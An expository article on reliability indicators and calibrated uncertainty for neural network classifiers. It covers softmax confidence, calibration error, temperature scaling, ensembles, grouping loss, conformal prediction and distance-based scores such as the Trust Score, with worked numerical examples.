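# Reliability indicators and calibrated uncertainty estimates for neural network predictions

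## What a network's output says about one prediction

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, a scan or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Its developers fit the network's parameters to labelled examples (the training data) and then measure its accuracy on labelled examples they kept back (held-out data). An accuracy of 90% is an average, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether the prediction for a particular scan is among the 10% that are wrong. Most classifiers also attach a number to each prediction, usually a probability. Even if this number tends to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, users may not be able to take it at face value. These two properties are easy to confuse.

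### From logits to a score

Take a photograph of a cat and a network with four classes: cat, dog, fox and rabbit. The network turns the pixels into one raw score per class, the logit. Suppose the logits are 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog, 1.0 for fox and 0 for rabbit. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

probability of a class = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

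The exponentials here are 54.6, 12.2, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 70.5, so the probabilities are 0.774, 0.173, 0.039 and 0.014. The network predicts cat, the class with the highest probability.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.774. The logit margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, here 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5. The margin depends only on those two logits, while the MSP depends on the logits of every class. An image with logits 4.0, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 would have the same margin of 1.5 but an MSP of only 0.599. With just two classes, both scores always rank predictions in the same order.

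Because the exponential grows fast, small changes in a logit can change the MSP a lot. Raising the cat logit from 4.0 to 5.0 raises the MSP from 0.774 to 0.903. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, give this as a reason why softmax outputs so often look confident. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%.

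### Two questions about one number

Someone given the cat prediction with its score of 0.774 can ask how often predictions with that score are right. They can also ask whether to rely on this prediction more than on another, such as a dog prediction with a score of 0.71.

A network is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give this standard definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, and calibrated confidences may not help a user decide which predictions in the group to trust. For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated.

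Choosing between predictions requires a reliability indicator, a number computed for one prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Only the order of the scores has to be meaningful. Halving every MSP would make the values wrong as probabilities, but they would work equally well as an indicator because their order would not change. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, build their method on this point and require only that a score rank predictions. The logit margin is an indicator of this kind, and a margin of 1.5 is clearly not a probability. Other indicators fall between 0 and 1 and can be mistaken for probabilities. The reliability score in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) averaged 0.579 over 259 correct predictions and 0.371 over 51 errors.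 A score of 0.579 there means that the prediction scores well above a typical error, not that it has a 58% chance of being right (84% of all the predictions were right).

The term "reliability diagram" can mislead, because the diagram plots calibration. It groups predictions by confidence and shows the accuracy of each group, so a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. It doesn't show which prediction within a group to prefer. Expected calibration error, the usual single-number summary of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, has the same limit.

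### Where the uncertainty comes from

A low score can have different causes. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might assign 50% to each answer in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and have no way to learn the result of the toss in advance. The coin toss is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the task itself, while the Swahili question is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has failed to learn.

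*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) applies the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to classifiers. Uncertainty is aleatoric when even a perfect model of the data could not remove it, as when two patients with identical recorded features have different diseases. Epistemic uncertainty is any mismatch between the distribution the classifier has learned and the one that produces the cases it is given. The mismatch can come from mistaken modelling assumptions, a small training set, or a change in the data after training.

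The usual way to measure the two parts uses an ensemble (several models trained for the same task) and entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is). Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their separate entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference. If two networks both give cat 0.5 and dog 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives cat 1.0 and the other gives dog 1.0, the average is still 0.5 and 0.5, so the total is still 1 bit and the MSP is still 0.5. But each network alone has zero entropy, so the whole bit counts as epistemic.

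The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the literature uses each term for several different quantities, and that the entropy difference can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure contradicts a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes. In Young's construction, all training inputs come from one region, where labels are coin flips, and the input in question lies in another, where a hidden bit fixes the label. The measure classes all the uncertainty about that label as epistemic. More data from the training region doesn't reduce it, but a single labelled example from the other region removes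 it. So "epistemic" is best taken to describe the source of the uncertainty, without implying that more of the same data will help.

### Three settings for testing a score

The mildest test is misclassification detection, which means using a score to separate a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones when the inputs come from the same source as the training data. Even here, the classifier can make errors with high confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that a well-known network misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and "stone wall" with 88%.

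An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. For image classification, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines an image as OOD if its true class is missing from the classifier's list. Any class the classifier picks would be wrong, so it should reject the input. A blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution if "dog" is on the list, although the blur may well cause an error. The benchmark also separates near from far OOD inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and truck, photographs of other objects are near, while handwritten digits and surface textures are far. This distinction is hard to judge by eye for ImageNet's thousand classes, so the benchmark instead groups datasets by how difficult they are for existing detectors.

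An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that the model gives a wrong prediction or a misleading confidence score. In a text example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman reprint, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the model's prediction from negative sentiment, which was correct, to positive. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) let an attacker shift each pixel of an image by at most 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255.

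### How to judge a ranking

The table lists ten invented predictions in order of score, seven right and three wrong. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if a user accepts predictions from the top down and stops there.

| Score | Outcome | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
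| 0.91 | right | 40% | 25.0% |
| 0.88 | right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 0.58 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random good case scores above a random bad one. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The error at 0.95 outscores five correct predictions, the error at 0.66 outscores one, and the error at 0.41 outscores none. The other 15 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tie would count as half a pair. The curve plots the share of good cases accepted against the share of bad cases accepted as the threshold falls. In OOD detection, the good cases are in-distribution inputs and the bad ones are OOD inputs. In adversarial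 detection, they are clean and attacked inputs.

AUROC covers all thresholds, while the false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR@95) is measured at one. The threshold is set so that at least 95% of good cases pass, and FPR@95 is the share of bad cases that also pass. In the table, all seven right predictions must pass, which puts the threshold at 0.58 and lets through two of the three errors, or 67%. Sources differ on which class they treat as positive, so readers need to check before comparing figures. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022) treated in-distribution inputs as positive, just as right predictions are treated here. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Treating errors as positive in the table gives five false alarms among seven right predictions, or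 71%, but does not change the AUROC.

Neither measure reflects the classifier's overall accuracy. Measures from selective classification do. In this setting, a model answers only when its score passes a threshold and refers the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the table's last column) against coverage (the third). In the table, referring the three lowest-scoring predictions cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. Averaging the last column gives the area under the curve (AURC), 0.187, where lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this discrete average, with a correction for tied scores. Detavernier and De Bock use an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows the same information by plotting the accuracy of the remaining predictions against the share rejected. Its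 average for the table is 1 − 0.187 = 0.813.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC puts excessive weight on the few most confident errors. Moving the error in third place up to first raises the AURC from 0.187 to 0.337, while moving the error in eighth place up to sixth raises it only to 0.217. Yet each move places an error above two more correct predictions and lowers the AUROC to the same 0.62. The paper's alternative measure penalizes both moves equally because it divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, whereas selective risk divides by the number accepted. When the paper compared 13 scores on six datasets, switching to the new measure changed the top three on five of the datasets.

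The same curve still works, with one change, when OOD inputs are mixed in with ordinary ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts every accepted OOD input as an error and computes coverage over the in-distribution inputs alone. Adding one OOD photograph with a score of 0.93 to the table raises the error rate at 70% coverage from one in seven to two in eight.

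### The softmax baseline

Letting a classifier decline to answer is much older than deep learning. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace this "reject option" to work by Chow in 1957. Earlier work on neural networks set the threshold for declining from the penalties assigned to errors and refusals. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper brought selective classification to deep networks and set the threshold from a target error rate instead.

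Hendrycks and Gimpel had by then proposed the MSP as the baseline that more sophisticated scores should beat, for both misclassification and OOD detection. In detecting misclassifications, it reached an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes. The MSP has remained competitive. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, Kalita and Singh measured an average AUROC of 0.876 for the MSP and 0.874 for the logit margin, so the two detect misclassifications about equally well.

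In the same experiments by Hendrycks and Gimpel, the wrong predictions still had an average MSP of 86% on digits, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. They took this as a sign that the MSP is misleading when read as a confidence, which may be right, but these averages alone do not establish it. The digit classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of its inputs, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier that accurate would make some of its errors at high confidence. Finding out whether 86% is too high requires counting how many of all the predictions with an MSP near 86% were right.

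## What a calibrated probability promises

Counting how many predictions near 86% were right tests only the probability of the predicted class. A network also gives a probability to every other class, and some decisions depend on those. Researchers therefore use three definitions of calibration, which *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) lists from strictest to weakest.

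### Three definitions

Suppose a network gives each of 100 photographs a probability of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and that 70 of them show cats, 10 dogs and 20 foxes. The network predicts cat each time with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, so it meets the definition given earlier, which researchers call top-label calibration. This definition doesn't cover the probabilities for dog and fox, which are both off by a factor of two.

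Classwise calibration requires that, for each class and each value q, a fraction q of the inputs that receive probability q for that class belong to it, whether or not the network predicts that class. Joint calibration is stricter. Among all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities, the classes must occur in exactly those proportions. A network can be classwise calibrated without being jointly calibrated, because errors can offset each other. For example, suppose the first probability in each list is for cats. If 60 of 100 photographs with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) show cats, and so do 40 of another 100 with (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), then the cat probability of 0.5 is correct for the 200 photographs together but wrong for each group of 100.

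*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example where the stricter definitions matter. Two models may give "no creature" the same top probability but divide the rest differently between "person" and "animal", and a self-driving car might need to act differently depending on that division. Joint calibration, which covers the full list of probabilities, is hard to test because with a thousand classes hardly any two inputs receive the same list. Most published measurements therefore concern only the predicted class.

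### Expected calibration error

Even top-label confidences rarely repeat exactly, so the usual measure groups similar ones. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and take a weighted average of the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in the bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

Pavlovic works through an example with nine predictions and five bins of equal width. The two lowest bins are empty.

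| Bin | Confidences | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.51 (wrong), 0.58 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.63 (wrong), 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 (wrong) | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to 0.104 before rounding. This number depends heavily on the choice of bins. The same nine predictions have an ECE of 0.049 with one bin and 0.176 with ten. Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel, as the underconfidence in the middle row and the overconfidence in the bottom row do with one bin. Narrow bins contain too few predictions to estimate accuracy reliably. With ten bins, the wrong prediction at 0.92 is alone in its bin, which therefore has an accuracy of 0 and a gap of 0.92.

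*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two biases in estimates of expected calibration error (ECE). Binning always lowers the estimate, and small samples always raise it. The upward bias is larger for less accurate models, which can distort comparisons. In one family of networks, whether the more accurate members appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins. Studies use different bins, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

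The weighting can also hide large errors at rare confidence levels behind small errors at common ones, as Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. For example, if 10 of 1,000 predictions are overconfident by 0.5, they add only 0.005 to the ECE. For a network that is nearly always very confident, the rare levels are the low ones, where a user would most want an accurate warning.

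### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct a network's confidence is to divide all its logits by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The cat photograph in the previous section has logits 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0. Setting T = 2 lowers its top probability from 0.774 to 0.546, and setting T = 0.5 raises it from 0.774 to 0.950.

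Developers choose T after training, with the network's parameters frozen. They record the network's logits on held-out examples and search for the T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood (−log of the probability given to the true class). Suppose a two-class network gives every held-out prediction a logit margin of 3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.953, but only 80% of the predictions are right. At confidence c the average loss is −(0.8 log c + 0.2 log(1 − c)), which is lowest at c = 0.8. A confidence of 0.8 requires a margin of 1.386, so T = 3/1.386 = 2.16, and the developers divide the logits of every new input by 2.16. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of each input's logits, so the predicted class never changes. The order of confidences across different inputs can change, as a later section explains.

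The examples must be held out because a network's confidence on its training data is misleading. Guo and colleagues suggest that large networks become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly, they can reduce their training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one phase of training on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on those images got worse. Fitting a temperature to the training images would amount to assuming that the network is almost always right.

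Guo and colleagues also compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, histogram binning to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.5%. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, and there were only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on.

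A single temperature can't correct errors that differ across confidence levels. Chakraborty and colleagues found the largest calibration gaps among the least confident predictions in standard datasets, and in the middle of the confidence range when some classes had few training examples. Their method gives each prediction its own temperature, T = a(1 − q) + b, where q is the share of held-out predictions with equal or lower confidence, and a and b are fitted. With a = b = 1, the temperature is 1.9 for a prediction at the 10th percentile of confidence and 1.05 for one at the 95th. They report lower calibration error than earlier post-hoc methods on image and text tasks.

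### Ensembles and dropout

Temperature scaling adjusts the output of one network, while a deep ensemble combines the outputs of several, often five or ten. Developers train these networks separately on the same task from different random starting weights, then average their probabilities for each class on each input. The networks tend to agree when the training data determine the answer. Otherwise, their answers depend more on random differences in training.

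Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble of networks but requires training only one. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step, and developers normally disable it when training ends. In the Monte Carlo version, they leave it on, run the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, and average the results, so each prediction takes more computation.

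Either method yields several lists of probabilities for one input, so developers can apply the entropy split introduced earlier. The entropy of a list p is −Σ p log₂ p over the classes. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 against "dog", the average is 0.7, and the entropy of the averaged probabilities, 0.881 bits, is the total uncertainty. The separate entropies are 0.469, 0.722 and 0.971. Their average, 0.721, is the aleatoric part, which leaves 0.161 bits for the epistemic part. Detavernier and De Bock compute the split from ten models, each trained on a random resample of the training data. Their models are simpler classifiers than neural networks, but the arithmetic is the same. The entropies can serve as reliability indicators because they can rank predictions, but none of them is the probability that a prediction is right.

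Averaging the probabilities from several networks does not guarantee a calibrated estimate. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that a combination of perfectly calibrated models is generally not calibrated itself. Suppose two networks for a two-class task always assign probability 0.8 to their predicted class, are each right 80% of the time, and make errors independently. When they agree, their shared answer is right in 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of cases, but the average probability is still 0.8.

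When an ensemble averages its networks' probabilities, the top probability of the result cannot exceed the average of the networks' top probabilities. Averaging therefore tends to improve calibration when the individual networks are overconfident and can worsen it when they are not. Developers who want to read an ensemble's output as a probability should check its calibration on held-out data and, if necessary, fit a temperature to it.

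### How well calibrated current networks are

The common claim that neural networks are overconfident goes back to 2017, when Guo and colleagues found ECE values of 4% to 10% for most of the networks they tested. A small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a more accurate 110-layer network was far too confident. This suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image models and found no such trend. Several of the newest and most accurate models, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), were also among the best calibrated.

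More recent networks often err in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were systematically underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the ViT, so most of its calibration error was a general underconfidence that a single temperature could correct. Label smoothing and other techniques that lower a network's confidence are common in newer training recipes and may be the cause, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

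Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, trained six networks to classify brain scans and found that 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Accuracy was about 95% on the full test set and 90% to 92% on images with no near-duplicate or shared patient in the training set. Confidence that matched the 95% figure would be several points too high for new patients. On the four medical datasets that Hekler and colleagues tested, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, so calibration rankings from ImageNet may not carry over to medical images.

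Comparisons made before temperature scaling can also mislead. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) compares ordinary training with evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. On one dataset, the evidential networks initially had a lower ECE (0.051 to 0.060) than the ordinarily trained networks (0.077 to 0.085). After temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each network, the evidential networks had a higher ECE (0.039 to 0.044, against 0.025 to 0.031).

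| Source | Network and task | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ViT, ImageNet | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| *A Controlled Audit* | Ordinary training, ultrasound | 0.077–0.085 | 0.025–0.031 |

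The same network can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, can classify images into categories that developers supply as words, and developers can tune it for particular categories. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the tuned model is underconfident on the categories used for tuning and overconfident on new ones, so a single temperature cannot correct both. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

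Current networks are often miscalibrated after training, and developers have to measure whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Temperature scaling usually reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) to a few hundredths on data from the same source.

### A promise about a group

Suppose the correction works perfectly, so that when a network makes 1,000 predictions at 0.8, 800 of them are right. Half of the inputs are clear images, on which the network is right 95% of the time (475 predictions), and half are blurred images, on which it is right 65% of the time (325 predictions). The ECE is zero, but 0.8 is too low for the clear images and too high for the blurred ones. If the user could tell the two kinds apart and accepted only the clear images, the error rate would fall from 20% to 5%. The user can't separate them by the calibrated probability, because it is 0.8 for all 1,000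 predictions.

Grouping loss measures what the shared score conceals. Perez-Lebel and colleagues define it with three quantities: the confidence S that the network states, the accuracy C among all predictions with that confidence, and the probability Q that the prediction is right given everything in the input. Here S and C are both 0.8, while Q is 0.95 or 0.65. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), then splits into three parts:

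Brier score = average of (S − C)² + average of (C − Q)² + average of Q(1 − Q)

The first term is the calibration loss, here 0. The middle term is the grouping loss, the variance of Q among predictions with the same confidence. It equals 0.15² = 0.0225 because every prediction is 0.15 away from its true probability. The last term, 0.1375, is uncertainty that no use of the input could remove. The three terms sum to 0.16, the Brier score of a constant confidence of 0.8 when the predictions are right 80% of the time.

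Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show why recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss. Histogram binning, isotonic regression and, in two-class tasks, temperature scaling use only the confidence, so predictions with the same confidence still share one after recalibration. Separating the clear images from the blurred ones requires more information about the input. A reliability indicator can provide it by scoring the clear images higher, even if its scores are not probabilities.

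Developers can't observe Q directly, but they can find a lower bound for the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs that share a confidence into regions and compare the accuracy in each. Suppose a rough division of the 1,000 images puts 400 clear and 100 blurred ones in one region and the rest in the other. The accuracies are 89% and 71%, each 0.09 from 0.8, so this division reveals 0.0081 of the 0.0225 grouping loss. A better division would reveal more. With real confidences, they also have to subtract the variation that binning creates. Their estimates showed grouping loss in both image and text networks.

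### Single cases and subgroups

A stricter requirement is that the probability be right for each input. A network that meets it is individually calibrated, with S equal to Q everywhere. Without further assumptions, no finite set of ordinary labelled data can show that a network has this property.

To see why, imagine two worlds in which a network gives a probability of 0.8 for every photograph. In the first, each prediction independently has an 80% chance of being right. In the second, the outcome for every possible photograph is fixed in advance. A randomly chosen 80% of the predictions are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong, with no pattern linking similar photographs. The 0.8 is correct for every photograph in the first world and for none in the second. But a tester who checks 1,000 different photographs, with one label each, will see about 800 right predictions scattered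 at random in either world. Testing more photographs would not help tell the two worlds apart, as long as none is repeated.

Assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities avoids this problem, but then the conclusion depends on the assumption. Pavlovic describes another option, a form of calibration that compares a model's probabilities for an image with the votes of many people who labelled it. This applies to single images, but it measures agreement with human uncertainty and needs many labels for each image.

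Multicalibration is a compromise between calibration over one large group and calibration for each single case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues trace it to 2018 work by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Developers choose a collection of subgroups, which may overlap, such as patients over 65 or scans from a particular machine. Within each subgroup, a fraction p of the predictions given probability p must be right. If the collection includes blurred images, assigning 0.8 to every prediction fails this test, because only 65% of the predictions on blurred images are right.

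One way to achieve multicalibration is to search the held-out data for a subgroup and a confidence level with a large gap, shift those predictions to close the gap, and repeat. In the example, moving the blurred images from 0.8 to 0.65 lowers the Brier score by 0.01125, and moving the clear images from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers it by the same amount, for a total of 0.0225. Every correction lowers the score, which can't go below zero, so a search that ignores gaps smaller than some tolerance eventually stops.

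The guarantee covers only the subgroups in the collection, and its precision depends on how much data each subgroup has. When the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 500 labelled predictions has a standard error of about 0.018, compared with 0.089 for an estimate from 20. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) treats single individuals as the extreme case of this approach. In that case, each subgroup has one member, so its observed accuracy is either 0% or 100%.

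### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes rather than a probability for one class. The set contains the true class with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The method works with any classifier, calibrated or not.

A common version requires one pass over held-out data. For each of 99 labelled examples, developers compute a score that is high when the network did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true class. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold (for n examples, the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up). For a new input, the set includes every class whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. The cat photograph, with 0.774 for cat, 0.173 for dog and 0.039 for fox, would get the set "cat or dog".

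The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 old examples and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption. The score of the new example's true class is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within the first 90 is at least 90%. A new scanner or a change in the mix of patients breaks the assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds.

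Like calibration, this coverage is an average. If the sets contain the true class for 100% of the easy inputs, which make up 80% of the total, and for 50% of the hard ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. This meets a 90% target, even though the sets miss the true class for half of the hard inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual input cannot be achieved here either, and that researchers have turned to guarantees for subgroups.

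*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports uneven calibration across demographic groups in a model built from decision trees. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by between 0.017 and 0.116, depending on the group. For the most overconfident group, standard conformal prediction sets contained the true answer only 88.7% of the time, one of the three largest shortfalls from the target.

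Developers can reduce the unevenness by setting a separate threshold for each group, if they know which groups matter. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method for when they don't. It learns soft groups from the network's internal features, so one input can belong partly to several. Separate thresholds require labelled examples from every group, with at least nine per group for 90% coverage. With fewer, the threshold would fall beyond the end of the sorted list, so the prediction set must include every class to keep the guarantee.

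## Indicators built from training data and known errors

The extra information needed to tell apart predictions with the same confidence usually comes from the network's training examples and a record of which examples it gets wrong.

### Density and local fit

Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, judge the reliability of a single prediction by two criteria, which they trace to 1992 work by Leonard and colleagues. A prediction meets the density criterion if the training data include similar inputs, and the local fit criterion if the model has small errors on those inputs.

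A prediction can meet one of the two criteria, density and local fit, and fail the other. In *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024) trained decision-tree models to correct weather forecasts at 11 sites in Australia. Such models do not extrapolate, so on a day hotter than any in the training data, the forecast may be poor however well the model did on ordinary days. That forecast would fail on density. A forecast would fail on local fit at a site where the model had seen many similar days but was often wrong by several degrees.

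Schulam and Saria's own method, resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), works on a model after training. It estimates how much a prediction would change if the model had learned from a different sample of the same kind of data. The traditional way to find out is the bootstrap. Developers draw a new training set from the old one at random, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all, then retrain the model and repeat. Because retraining a network many times is expensive, RUE replaces each retraining with one calculation:

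new parameters = old parameters − H⁻¹L(w − 1)

Here w counts how often each example appears in the new set, and L holds the gradients, which describe how each example's loss changes with the parameters. H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters change. RUE repeats the calculation for many random draws. Its score is the spread of the resulting predictions, and a larger spread means a less reliable prediction.

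With a large training set, the squared score is approximately a sum over training examples of the squared error on each example multiplied by that example's similarity to the new input. Two inputs count as similar if changing the parameters affects the model's outputs for them in related ways, so similarity depends on the model.

Suppose a simple model predicts the price of a house as the average training price in its district. The squared RUE score then equals the mean squared error in the district divided by the number of training houses there, so it reflects both criteria. The last column shows an older method, the Laplace approximation, which uses the Hessian but ignores the errors.

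| District | Training houses | Typical error ($1,000s) | RUE score | Laplace score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |

RUE gives worse scores to district B, which has little data, and district C, where the model fits badly. The Laplace score does not distinguish C from A. But RUE can still give a good score to inaccurate predictions when there is a lot of training data, because a large sample makes the estimate of the average price more precise without making individual prices predictable. A district with 10,000 training houses and a typical error of 50 would score 0.5, better than district A, although its predictions would be five times further off.

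Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight tasks that involve predicting a number, such as a house price or the strength of concrete, using networks with only 50 hidden units. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error exceeded a set tolerance. On most datasets and at most tolerances, RUE detected wrong predictions better than both the Laplace approximation and a direct estimate of how densely training inputs surround the new one. On a power-plant dataset, no method did much better than chance, with every AUROC below 0.56. Larger networks would need approximations, because the Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria left these approximations for future work.

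### The Trust Score

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim et al., 2018) introduced a simpler approach, the Trust Score, which compares distances. The score needs only the training data and the predicted class, so it works with any classifier. Computing it takes two steps.

The first step filters each class separately. For every training example, developers find the radius of the smallest ball around it that contains k examples of its class (Jiang and colleagues used k = 10). A large radius means the example lies in a sparse region. They then drop the fraction α of examples with the largest radii and keep the rest as the class's dense points. This removes outliers such as a dog photograph labelled "cat", which could otherwise make the region around it appear to belong to the cat class.

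The second step measures the distance from the new input to the closest dense point of each class:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

Suppose a network predicts "cat" for a photograph that is 2 units from the nearest dense cat point and 6 units from the nearest dense point of any other class. The score is 6/2 = 3, which supports the prediction. If the nearest dense cat point were instead 12 units away and the nearest other class were dog, at 6 units, the score would be 6/12 = 0.5, a warning that the photograph looks more like a dog.

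Because the Trust Score is a ratio, it does not show how far an input is from the training data. A photograph 1 unit from the cats and 3 from the dogs scores 3/1 = 3, and one 100 units from the cats and 300 from the dogs also scores 300/100 = 3. Yet the second photograph is unlike anything in the training data and fails the density criterion.

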